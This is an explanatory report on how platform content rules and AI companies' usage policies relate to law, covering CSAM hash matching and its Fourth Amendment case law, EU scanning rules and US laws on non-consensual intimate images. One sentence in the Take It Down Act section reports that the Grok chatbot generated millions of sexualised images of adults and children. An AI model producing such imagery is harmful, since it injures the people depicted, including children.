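# From company harm categories to law: online platforms and AI safety policies

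## Harm taxonomies, and four ways a company's rule can become law

Online platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok publish rules about what people may post, and use staff and software to remove material that breaks them. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models publish similar rules about how customers may use the models, and some also publish plans for limiting the most serious risks from their most capable systems. Some of the terms, lists and procedures in these company documents later appeared in legislation. In a few cases, legislatures appear to have copied categories that companies coined. In several others, the term came from campaigners or from criminal law older than any platform, and the companies supplied only a procedure or a piece of technology.

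A harm taxonomy is an ordered set of categories that defines which content, conduct or risk counts as harmful and how severe it is. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) groups the rules of Facebook and Instagram under four headings: violence and criminal behaviour, safety, objectionable content, and integrity and authenticity. The first includes terrorism and organised hate, drugs and firearms, and incitement. A moderator who reviews a post offering a pistol for sale can therefore place it under drugs and firearms and apply that rule.

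The same material could be grouped in other ways. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024) compared taxonomies from platforms, universities and non-profit bodies and found that they put the same harm under different headings, partly because some categories describe the content (an insult), others the intention behind it (a scam), and others its effect on the victim (emotional damage). The number of categories varies too. The World Economic Forum (2023) offers six, hoping that shared definitions will make action across borders easier. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) uses thirteen, aligned with TikTok's own guidelines, because coarser schemes hide differences between harms.

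### Why companies needed categories first

In mid-2006, a team of sixty at YouTube reviewed every video that users flagged. Ten of them handled breaches of the site's rules, using a one-page list that covered topics such as animal abuse, blood and nudity. By that autumn the list had grown to a six-page booklet. Uploads grew from twenty hours of video a minute in May 2009 to forty-eight two years later, and YouTube gradually replaced its general standards with detailed rules and lists of exceptions.

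Facebook made the same change. Its early moderators learned, more or less, to take down whatever made them feel bad. That worked tolerably while most of them were recent American college students judging posts by other American college students, but it stopped working once the company had reviewers in Dublin and Hyderabad. Dave Willner, who wrote most of the first long rulebook in 2009 (about 15,000 words), later explained that forty people told to delete racist posts will disagree about which posts are racist. He replaced value words with features that a reviewer can observe. For threats of violence, Facebook's team settled on four: time, place, method and target. Moderators removed any post that specified at least three.

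Companies, unlike parliaments, also had to apply their rules in many countries at once. In late 2006 the Thai government announced that it would block YouTube because of twenty videos. Some of them mocked the king, a crime in Thailand that carried up to fifteen years in prison. Google, YouTube's owner, agreed to block most of the videos inside Thailand. When Turkey demanded the worldwide removal of videos insulting the founder of the Turkish republic, Google refused, and Turkey blocked the site.

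Legislatures were also under less pressure because a court takes one case at a time, hears both sides, and can work out over years what a vague word means. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 left most moderation choices to the companies, since it protects them from most liability for users' posts and for removing posts in good faith. Criminal law already defined some harmful material, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which US federal statute has called child pornography, but the law had no instruction that a reviewer could apply in seconds.

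Platforms now make far more moderation decisions than any court system could handle. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* collects the decisions that platforms must report under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. It received about 3.7 billion decisions in six months, 42% of them made by software alone. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms made 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, rather than in response to reports of illegal content.

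Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) counts a restriction under local law only where the post does not also break Meta's own rules. A post that breaks both is counted as a breach of the company's rules, so the 99% does not mean that nearly everything removed was lawful. Fast enforcement also leads to mistakes. Meta estimated the precision of its enforcement in the first half of 2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which implies that eight or nine of every hundred actions were mistakes.

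### Three kinds of company document

Terms of service are the contract and rules under which a platform lets people use it. The company alone writes them, and every user must accept the same text or leave. *Glossary of Platform Law and Policy Terms* (Belli, Zingales and Curzi, 2021) includes any policy that the main contract links to, such as community guidelines, so Facebook's rules on threats are contract terms even though few users think of them that way. The company can also enforce the contract itself by technical means, such as deleting a post, without asking a judge. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a host that removes a post must now send the user a statement of reasons citing either a law or its own terms, as the European Commission explains, and the user can appeal. In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

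A usage policy is an AI company's set of rules on what customers may not do with its models. Unlike a platform's rules, which deal mostly with posts that other people see, a usage policy deals with conduct that may be private or take place inside another firm's product. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models, has universal standards that bind every user and further requirements for uses that pose an elevated risk of harm to individuals. The main sanction is loss of access. Under OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, the company may withhold the service, and users can appeal. These texts change often. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clarified protections for children and teenagers, clarified requirements for high-stakes uses, and approval requirements for national security and law enforcement work.

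A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. "Catastrophic" means very large loss of life or property, though the laws that use the word attach different numbers to it. The core of the framework is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the document calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that once a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, the company must guard the model's files more closely and block more kinds of request before release. The harm categories therefore describe what a model could do, and the company tests for these abilities before anyone is harmed. Since 2025, state and EU laws have begun to require such documents.

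### Hashing: how a platform recognises a file it has seen before

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and it lets a company recognise the same or a similar file without storing the original. Hashing recurs throughout the history of platform rules because it lets many companies reuse one judgement about an image. *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (Farid, 2021) describes two stages. In the first, a person or a program identifies a harmful image, and software adds the image's hash to a database. In the second, the platform computes a hash for each image a user uploads and compares it with the database. If the two match, the platform blocks the upload, sends it to a reviewer, reports it, or takes another action that its policy prescribes.

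The simplest kind is the exact hash, also known as a cryptographic or hard hash. MD5, a widely used method, turns any file into 32 characters. Farid hashed a text file containing the title of his article, then changed the title's first letter from a capital A to a lowercase one and got 32 entirely different characters. An exact match is therefore very strong evidence that two files are identical. But exact matching is easy to evade, since altering a single pixel of a picture produces a new hash.

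Perceptual hashes are meant to survive small alterations. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK's communications regulator, works through a simplified example:

1. Turn the picture grey and shrink it.
2. Cut it into a grid of five squares by five.
3. Average the brightness within each square.
4. Give each square a 1 or a 0, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average of all of them.

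The result is a string of 25 digits. A resized or recompressed copy should yield the same string or one very close to it.

"Very close" needs a number, and this is the similarity threshold. Farid illustrates it with a deliberately crude hash that records only a picture's average red, green and blue. A photograph of a welder comes out as (92, 88, 73). A recompressed copy might come out as (91, 88, 73), and a photograph of a sunflower as (155, 153, 17). The distance between two such hashes is

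d = √((r₁ − r₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

which gives 1 for the welder and its copy and about 106 for the welder and the sunflower. The software declares a match when d falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 5, the copy matches and the sunflower does not. Raising it catches more heavily altered copies, and also more pictures that have nothing to do with the original. Each platform can set the threshold to suit its purpose, so two companies using the same hash and the same database can get different matches.

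The error rates of the widely used systems are in dispute. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested PhotoDNA on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Microsoft and Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find CSAM. At a threshold of 150, it falsely matched one pair of different pictures and missed 24.1% of the matches it should have made. At 175, it missed 17.8% but made 32 false matches. In 2023, the European Commission had told the EU's Parliament and Council that the false positive rate was at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace that figure to a 2019 report by Farid that does not explain how he reached it.

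Some of the gap depends on what one counts. Two hundred thousand photographs make about 20 billion pairs, so one false match at the stricter threshold is a rate of roughly 1 in 20 billion comparisons, not far from the official figure. But a platform compares each upload with a whole list. In a collection of a million pictures, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that about 1 in 20,000 would falsely match some other picture at a threshold of 150, and about 1 in 600 at 175. They had no access to real CSAM and used mostly frontal portraits, which resemble one another more than photographs in general do, so the rates in actual use may be lower.

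A correct match shows only that an upload closely resembles a listed file. Whether that file belongs on the list depends on who added it and what definition they used. Hashing also compares whole pictures, not the things in them. Ofcom points out that similar photographs of two different hamburgers may match, while very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* accordingly advises platforms to have people check a larger share of matches where the software is set to catch more, or where nobody has verified the hashes. The Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* (2026), an industry account, notes that hashing detects only material that someone has already identified, which is why companies also use classifiers, programs that estimate whether an unfamiliar image is abusive.

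### The four routes

A company's rule or practice can enter the law in four ways, and one statute may use several of them.

| Route | What the law does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Repeats a term or definition that a company wrote | The DSA gives legal status to "trusted flaggers", YouTube's name for people whose reports it reviewed first |
| Mandating | Requires a practice that companies already followed, using legal definitions of its own | The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, as many already did on a slower or looser timetable |
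| Pointing | Refers to a document, rating or list that a private body keeps, and gives it legal effect | The DSA lets a platform cite its own terms as the ground for removing a post |
| Permitting | Removes a legal obstacle to something companies do voluntarily | A temporary EU regulation of 2021 let messaging services go on scanning for CSAM despite privacy rules |

Each route hands over a different amount of power. A legislature that copies a company's definition adopts the company's judgement about what is harmful, but the text changes only if the legislature amends it. Pointing to a private body's list is more open-ended, because that body can later rewrite the list and change the law's effect without a vote. A legislature that mandates a company's practice defines the harm itself and takes only the method from the company. Permitting a practice, such as scanning, decides the least, because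 a company can stop if it no longer wants to do it.

### Testing a claimed case

A statute that resembles an older company policy may owe it nothing. Each case calls for the same four checks:

- Who used the term or practice first?
- How close is the wording?
- What does the drafting record show?
- Did company and legislature both draw on a third source?

It helps to run them separately for the word and for the practice, because the two often have different histories.

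Company policies change, so the version to compare with a statute is the one in force when legislators were drafting it. The relevant date for the statute is when the bill first appeared, because companies can change their policies in anticipation of a law. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) lists "an evolving landscape of laws and regulations" among the things the company considers when it revises its rules. Where a policy and a statute match, the company may have been following the legislature.

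In a law's wording, unusual details are the best evidence of borrowing. A law that defined a threat by time, place, method and target, and required any three of the four, would be very hard to explain without Facebook's rulebook, whereas a law against "violent threats" would be no evidence of borrowing from Facebook. The same applies to the order and grouping of categories. Taxonomies sort the same harms so differently that a statute reproducing one company's grouping would be real evidence of borrowing.

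The drafting record (committee reports, testimony, responses to consultations) can show that a law borrowed from a company's rule, while resemblance only suggests it. The strongest evidence is a company submission proposing a phrase that later appears in a bill. Finding nothing in the record is weaker evidence against borrowing, because lobbyists also talk to legislators' staff in private, so the fair conclusion is usually that borrowing is unproven.

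A case that a company's rule became law can pass the other three checks and still fail because the rule and the law share an earlier source. Platforms and many laws ban harassment, but Belli and colleagues' glossary traces the legal concept to feminist lawyers in the United States, who in the 1980s won recognition of harassment as a form of sex discrimination. Hate speech also has an earlier legal source, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which in 1966 called for a prohibition on advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination or violence. Sometimes the company's list is itself borrowed. GIFCT, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, runs a hash database for the technology industry, and its criteria at first covered images and videos from groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. A law that named the same groups could have taken them directly from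 the UN list.

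## Child abuse images: the industry's four categories and its hash lists

The law defined child sexual abuse material long before companies had a shared way of labelling it. When a US platform reports such an image, its staff or software often attach one of four codes (A1, A2, B1 or B2). The codes belong to the Tech Coalition, the industry's body against online child abuse, and its members adopted them voluntarily. The letter stands for the child's apparent age and the number for what the image shows.

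| Apparent age | 1: a sex act | 2: "lascivious exhibition" without a sex act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: before puberty | A1 | A2 |
| B: past the onset of puberty, apparently under 18 | B1 | B2 |

Reviewers rarely know a child's real age, so they judge it from everything in the picture. US criminal law uses the term "lascivious exhibition" for a sexualised display of a child's body, which can make a picture illegal even if it shows no sex act.

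### Where the four categories came from

Section 2256 of the US criminal code defines child pornography through a list of five kinds of sexually explicit conduct. Category 1 of the grid repeats the first four in the statute's order, sub-clauses included, and adds the word "degradation". Category 2 is the fifth. The grid's guidance on category 2 draws on *United States v. Dost* (1986), in which a federal court in California set out six factors for recognising a lascivious image. The guidance repeats two of them almost word for word: whether the focal point is the child's genitals, and whether the picture's maker meant to elicit a sexual response in the viewer.

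Even the line at puberty has a precedent in law, since federal sentencing guidelines lengthen sentences for images of a "prepubescent minor" or a child under twelve. The close match in wording is good evidence that the companies borrowed from the law. The companies added the format, a two-character code that a reviewer can assign in seconds and that someone at another organisation can understand without opening the image.

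The companies' agreement on the grid is hard to date exactly. Google was putting A1 on its reports by June 2015, and a federal appeals court later described the scheme as the work of "various electronic service providers". TSPA, the professional association for people who work in content moderation, lists the published document under 2023.

Companies send the codes to the authorities through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit organisation in the United States. NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports from companies and the public and passes them to the police. NCMEC's *CyberTipline 2022 Report* (2023) dates the service to 1998. An earlier reporting law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 13032*, already required any provider that learned of an apparent offence to report it to the CyberTipline. That law took its definition from section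 2256. The companies therefore turned a definition written by Congress into their four codes.

Investigators need a way to sort the reports. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million in 2023, 35.9 million of them from companies, according to NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)*. NCMEC put the share of reports that contain too little to act on at just over half for 2022, according to TikTok's account in the Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*. A code at least lets NCMEC's staff look first at the reports that involve the youngest children and the worst abuse. Congress has not made the codes compulsory. The guidelines that NCMEC issued under the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that widened the reporting duty, create no obligations beyond those in the statutes.

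A grid built on US law works less well elsewhere. British sentencing guidelines, for example, also use the letters A, B and C, but to rank the conduct, regardless of the child's age. INHOPE, the international association of hotlines for reporting such material, describes its 2023 attempt to solve this problem in *What is the Universal Classification Schema?* A working group compared national laws and identified the features they depend on. Hotline analysts then label a core set of images by those features, and each country's hotline and police classify the same images under their own law. Comparing the labels with these classifications shows which combinations of labels count as illegal in each country.

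### Hash lists and the law of 2008

The companies played a larger part in the history of the shared hash lists they check uploads against. In June 2006 Microsoft announced that it had joined AOL, EarthLink, United Online and Yahoo in a Technology Coalition inside NCMEC, with $1 million in initial funding (Microsoft, 2006). Campus Safety's *5 Companies Combining To Combat Child Internet Exploitation* (2006) listed a central clearinghouse for known images among the coalition's aims.

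Two years later Congress passed the PROTECT Our Children Act of 2008. One of its provisions, section 2258C of the criminal code, let NCMEC give companies hash values and other identifiers of reported images so that they could stop the images from spreading. Companies did not have to use them. The industry's plan came before the law, which makes a link likely but does not prove that the companies asked for the provision. The plan was also not purely the industry's. Sean Litton of the Tech Coalition told the journalist Lissa Harris that the group began with NCMEC as its sponsor and became a separate organisation only five to ten years later.

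Microsoft, Farid and Dartmouth College introduced PhotoDNA in 2009, after the statute was passed. Google introduced CSAI Match, which compares videos, in 2014, and Meta introduced PDQ for photographs and a companion tool for video in 2019. In a 2023 survey by the Tech Coalition, 89% of its members used at least one image matcher, 59% at least one video matcher and 57% at least one classifier for uncatalogued material.

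Members most often match against two hash lists, one from NCMEC and one from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity. Companies also contribute to these lists. Sony's games division, for example, reports what it finds to NCMEC, which turns the reported files into hashes and shares them with other companies. A Sony reviewer's judgement can therefore lead to a blocked upload on an unrelated service.

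Reporting is the only part of this system that Congress made compulsory. Under section 2258A, which replaced the earlier reporting law in 2008, a provider with actual knowledge of an apparent offence must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible, and faces a fine if it knowingly and wilfully fails to do so. The section expressly imposes no duty to "search, screen, or scan", so a company that does not look will have little to report. Apple, which in 2022 dropped a plan to scan users' photographs, made 267 reports in 2023, while Amazon's photo storage service made 25,497.

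### *United States v. Wilson*: a match that nobody had looked at

On 4 June 2015 Google's software flagged four files attached to emails in Luke Wilson's account and automatically sent them to the CyberTipline, each labelled A1. No one at Google had opened the files. The software had matched them to images that Google employees, trained on the federal definition, had previously viewed and classified. Google stored only the hashes of those earlier images.

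NCMEC's staff added the approximate location of Wilson's internet addresses and forwarded the report, also without opening the files. An officer of the San Diego task force on internet crimes against children then opened all four files without a warrant. He described them in detail in a warrant application to search Wilson's email account, where he found messages in which Wilson offered to pay for new abuse images. A second warrant, for Wilson's home, led to a thumb drive holding thousands of images. Wilson received an eleven-year sentence.

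In the appeal, the court had to decide whether the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution allowed an officer to open, without a warrant, a file that only a company's software had examined. The amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private parties. If a private person searches something and hands over what they find, officers may repeat that search without a warrant. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) that the officers must not learn anything that the private search had not already revealed.

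A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, answered no. Berzon (2021), in *United States v. Wilson*, gave four reasons for the court:

- The officer learned something new. Google's report conveyed that the files matched images that some employee had once classified as illegal. The officer saw what the files actually showed, and used it to get a warrant and to prosecute.
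- He intruded further on Wilson's privacy than Google had, because he was the first person to look at the attachments.
- The government had not proved that the earlier images were exact duplicates. A Google manager's two-page declaration described the matching only vaguely.
- Even exact duplicates would not have helped, since a Google employee who looks at another user's copy does not thereby search Wilson's email.

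The court vacated the conviction. Google's A1 label did little to help the prosecution, partly because the officer had left it out of his warrant application, along with any account of how Google identified the files. In any case, the label gives only an age band and a broad type of conduct. The San Diego task force has since begun getting a warrant before opening files that nobody at the company has viewed.

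Other courts have reached the opposite result. Wilson also faced state charges over the same four images, and in 2020 the California Court of Appeal held that the officer's viewing of them was lawful. Inside Privacy (2021), the law firm Covington's blog, counted the Fifth and Sixth Circuits against the Ninth's position and the Tenth and Eleventh as close to it. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit reasoned that a detective who opened a file with a matching hash merely confirmed what he had already learned from the match. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit treated a reliable match as giving the police near certainty about the file's content. Miller had not challenged the reliability of Google's software, but a defendant who did so today could cite the dispute over PhotoDNA's error rates.

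In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that a Google match did not entitle the police to open the file without a warrant. It upheld the conviction, however, because the officers had relied in good faith on the law at the time.

### Why compulsory scanning could weaken prosecutions

All these cases assume that the company searched on its own initiative. Google's manager stated in the declaration that the company monitors its platform "independently and voluntarily". If Google had scanned on the government's behalf, the scan would have been a government search and would have needed its own justification under the Fourth Amendment.

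The test comes from *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), in which a murder suspect's wife gave the police his guns and clothing. The Supreme Court asked whether she had acted as an "instrument or agent" of the state, and found that she had not. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that required railways to test crews for drugs after serious accidents and permitted testing in some other situations. The Court treated even the permitted tests as government action because the government had removed the legal barriers to them, made plain that it wanted them, and claimed a share in the results.

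A law that ordered companies to scan would be much closer to *Skinner* than to *Coolidge*. Software would search every customer's files on the government's orders, without a warrant or any suspicion of the customer. Defendants could then ask judges to exclude the match and everything the police found because of it, so the law might produce more reports but fewer convictions.

The present statute avoids this by requiring reports while stating that it imposes no duty to search. Appeals courts have accepted this distinction in cases about AOL (*United States v. Stevenson*, 2013) and Yahoo and Facebook (*United States v. Rosenow*, 2022). They have been less willing to treat NCMEC as private. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a governmental entity, or at least the government's agent, because of the powers and duties Congress had given it. In that case,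 an NCMEC analyst had opened an email with four attachments, although AOL's software had matched only one of them.

One reply from supporters of a duty to scan is that hash matching may not be a search at all. The Supreme Court has allowed a chemical test that reveals only whether a powder is cocaine (in *Jacobsen*), and a sniff by a drug dog during a traffic stop (in *Illinois v. Caballes*, 2005), because nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in contraband. A hash match against a list of illegal images resembles the chemical test. But the argument depends on an accurate list and a strict matching threshold, and it does not cover software that scans ordinary messages for signs of grooming, meaning an adult's approach to a child for sexual purposes.

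Another reply relies on the outcome in *Skinner*, where the Court counted the drug tests as government searches but upheld them because their purpose was railway safety rather than prosecution. That reasoning fits scanning poorly, because scan results go to the police by design. The Court also rejected a similar defence in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), where a public hospital had shared pregnant patients' drug tests with prosecutors. A legislature could also avoid an explicit order by making companies liable for failing to reduce abuse on their services and letting them choose the means. Whether that counts as compulsion would depend on how much real choice companies had left. Congress has never enacted a duty to scan, so no court has had to decide the question, but the risk to prosecutions is serious enough to explain why US law still leaves scanning to the companies.

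### Britain makes matching a duty

British law has no equivalent obstacle, since judges there can usually admit evidence unless it would make the trial unfair. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to reduce the risk of illegal content, and Ofcom's codes of practice specify how. The first codes took effect in March 2025 and call for hash matching against known CSAM on large services with a medium or high risk of such images, on somewhat smaller services where the risk is high, and on high-risk file-storage and file-sharing services of any size. Providers may choose other measures, but a provider that follows the codes counts as having complied.

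In this case of mandating, the definition of the illegal images comes from British criminal law, the method from the companies, and the hashes from bodies with expertise in identifying the material, such as the IWF. The Act bars Ofcom from using the codes to recommend scanning privately communicated content. For that, Ofcom needs a separate power to issue a notice to a particular service.

### The European exemption that lapsed and came back

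In the EU, the dispute is about scanning private messages. Companies had scanned messaging and webmail services for years, arguably lawfully, under the general data protection rules. On 21 December 2020 a new telecommunications code brought these services under the stricter ePrivacy directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. This made the scanning unlawful unless new legislation allowed it. In July 2021 the EU passed a temporary regulation that exempted voluntary scanning for CSAM, and in 2024 it extended the regulation to 3 April 2026.

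The exemption is narrow. Under the current text, the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), a company that scans must still have a legal ground in data protection law, publish its error rates, and delete data it no longer needs. The preamble adds that companies cannot justify an interference with privacy merely by having used the technology before the rules changed. Company practice still influences the legal standard, though, because the preamble calls for the least intrusive technology in line with "the state of the art in the industry".

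Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reported that talks on another extension between Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, broke down on 16 March. Ten days later Parliament voted the extension down, and Catherine De Bolle, the head of Europol, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations. The exemption expired on 3 April.

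In July the Council put the rules forward again as a new regulation, at a stage where Parliament needed an absolute majority of 361 votes to reject them. Members voted against the rules by 314 to 276, according to a count by the campaigner Patrick Breyer, quoted in a later update to Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. This was short of 361, so the regulation survived, but Parliament added an exclusion for end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The Council adopted the amended text on 23 July 2026, and it applies until 3 April 2028.

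### Talks on a permanent law

The permanent law has been under discussion since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation that critics soon named "chat control". The proposal would have let authorities order companies to search even encrypted messages, by checking them on the user's device before encryption. Parliament and, eventually, the Council rejected that part.

In October, Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that the Council now wants to drop compulsory orders and make voluntary scanning permanent, while Parliament now wants to keep compulsory orders but aim them as narrowly as possible. Parliament also wants companies that scan voluntarily to match only against the database of a planned EU Centre. Until now, they have relied mainly on the database of NCMEC, a private American organization. Negotiators agreed on the Centre's tasks at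 the end of September but not on the rules for private messages.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what voluntary scanning may look for. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November, in which at least nine governments wanted scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming, and some would accept known images only. The Council fears that searches confined to individual suspects would find less than companies find now. In Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026), Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, answered that no text allowing mass surveillance would survive in court.

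The protection of encrypted messages had seemed settled but is in doubt again. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association warned that the Irish presidency of the Council had proposed removing this explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association thinks this could lead to scanning on users' devices. The day before national ambassadors met on 2 December, Breyer (2026) reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against scanning without suspicion.

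Negotiators are due to meet on 8 December 2026, but a deal then is far from certain. Without one, the temporary exemption stays in force until April 2028, and the companies that now scan private messages (Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo) can choose whether to continue.

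## Intimate images shared without consent: from platform bans to the Take It Down Act

Companies had a legal definition of child abuse images to work from, but they had much less to go on for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude images, real or synthetic, shared without the consent of the person shown. A nude photograph that an adult takes willingly is legal to make and own, and until the mid-2010s most US states had no law that made it a crime for a former partner to post it. Some states had strong laws against voyeurism, but these did not help people who had willingly given a picture to a partner, as Franks (2014) pointed out in a guide for the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), an American campaign group.

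### State laws and platform bans

Before 2013, only three states punished the unauthorised disclosure of adults' explicit images, according to *'Revenge Porn' Reform* (2016) by Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who also directed CCRI's work on legislation and technology policy. In 2013 California passed a law that covered pictures taken with consent during a relationship and posted after it ended, AFP reported in *Twitter latest to ban 'revenge porn'* (The Express Tribune, 2015). By May 2014 ten states had such laws, and by July 2017 thirty-eight states and Washington, D.C. did.

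Reddit announced a ban on intimate images shared without consent on 24 February 2015, after criticism for letting users share hacked nude pictures of Hollywood stars. Twitter followed on 11 March, and Facebook later that month. Vice's *Here's What Content Facebook Will Restrict With Its New Community Guidelines* (2015) described Facebook's move as a little late. On 19 June Google promised to remove such images from its search results when the person shown asked. Singhal's *"Revenge porn" and Search* (2015) compared the new rule to Google's existing treatment of bank account numbers and signatures. In July Microsoft opened a page for reporting such images.

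The first state laws came before the company bans, but most came after. That order is consistent with influence in either direction, but the same campaigners worked on both the laws and the company policies. Franks drafted a model statute in 2013 that became the template for many state laws and for a 2016 federal bill that Congress did not pass. She also worked with technology companies on their policies, and she welcomed Twitter's rule change on Twitter the day it was made.

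The companies had their own reason to move early. Reddit's head of community, writing for CNNMoney, complained that police would first ask where the offence took place, and that "The Internet" was not an answer they could use. Reddit received few removal requests at first, with fifteen in the five weeks after its announcement and two in the weeks after that.

### Who coined the words

Intimate images shared without consent were popularly called "revenge porn," a term Merriam-Webster had added to its dictionary by 2017. Campaigners dislike both words because many people who post these images are hackers or extortionists who aren't seeking revenge, and the people shown did not set out to make pornography. The term can also lead to badly drafted laws, since legislators who picture a jealous ex-boyfriend may write a law that covers only vengeful motives.

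Franks and CCRI preferred the term "nonconsensual pornography". Franks (2014) told legislators in *Drafting an Effective 'Revenge Porn' Law* that "revenge porn" was the colloquial term for it. Companies then took up the campaigners' phrase. In about 2015, the California Attorney General's *Industry Appendix of Resources on Non-Consensual Distribution Of Sexually Intimate Images* collected statements from the main platforms. Google used the heading "Non-consensual Porn", Yahoo and Tumblr used the full phrase, and Microsoft called "revenge porn" an unartful name. Microsoft and Yahoo referred readers to CCRI.

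The origin of "NCII" is less clear. Some feminist writers credit two Brazilian organisations, Coding Rights and InternetLab, with "non-consensual dissemination of intimate images", but similar phrases were already in use in the United States in 2015. In March, *Twitter bans revenge porn* (Larson, 2015) described Reddit's policy as a ban on "nonconsensual intimate images". In June, *Google Will Remove Nude Or Sexually Explicit Images Shared Without Consent* (Without My Consent, 2015) used "nonconsensual distribution of intimate images". Several people probably arrived at these descriptive phrases separately, and there is no sign that a platform coined them.

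Scholars and activists introduced the term "image-based sexual abuse" to place the harm alongside other sexual violence. The British law professors Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley did much to establish it. Maddocks, who interviewed thirty activists, experts and scholars from twelve countries, lists it with "digital rape" among the replacements that activists proposed for "revenge porn". *Mapping the Burden*, a 2026 Harvard study of seven platforms by Harlan, Jo and Crockett, reports that TikTok now frames its own rule this way.

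None of these names has become standard. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, a 2025 post from an American project on technology and domestic violence, uses another abbreviation, NDII, for the nonconsensual distribution of intimate imagery. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, found 31 different terms on eight platforms in 2025.

### The wording of the federal law

Congress passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The case that started it began in October 2023, when classmates of two high school students used "nudify" tools, which produce a fake nude from an ordinary photograph, on pictures from the students' social media profiles. At a hearing the following June, the families asked Congress to act. The bill's sponsors promoted it with the campaigners' vocabulary, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Klobuchar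 Bill to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'* used both "NCII" and "deepfake revenge pornography".

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) draws its wording from earlier statutes rather than from platform rules. It uses the term "intimate visual depiction" and takes the definition, a list of body parts and sexual acts, from a 2022 federal law that lets victims sue the person who disclosed an image. Texas already had an offence of disclosing "intimate visual material". Twitter's 2015 rule banned "intimate photos or videos that were taken or distributed without the subject's consent", and its only close match with the Act is the word "intimate".

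The criminal part of the Act is also narrower than Twitter's rule, which turned on consent alone. To convict someone for publishing a real image of an adult, prosecutors must show all of the following:

- The publisher knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the image was made or obtained.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
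- The image is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is under 18 and the publisher meant to humiliate the minor or to arouse someone. Agreeing to have a picture taken, or sending it to one person, does not count as consent to publish it.

The Take It Down Act has a separate term for synthetic images, "digital forgery". It means an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with software, AI or other technical means, and that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic one. For forgeries of adults, the offense requires lack of consent to publication, instead of the expectation of privacy required for authentic images. A cartoon falls outside the definition. An otherwise convincing fake with a visible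 "AI-generated" label is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether the label is part of the image "as a whole".

Platforms use different terms for the same thing. Harlan and colleagues found "deepfake" in the rules of Meta and Reddit and "AI-generated sexual content" in Snapchat's. X (formerly Twitter) still referred to pictures that were "taken or appear to be taken" without consent, and Google's policy, last updated in 2023, did not mention AI-generated images directly. X's outdated rule mattered in late 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI, produced an estimated three million sexualised images of adults and children within days of gaining an image-editing feature on X.

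### A removal procedure modelled on copyright law

The Act also requires platforms to remove an image when the person shown asks. Companies had been doing this for a decade. Google took requests through a web form, and Microsoft through a page available in 38 languages. Microsoft removed links and files worldwide. Pinterest required people reporting an image to state that they were the person shown, but did not ask for proof of identity.

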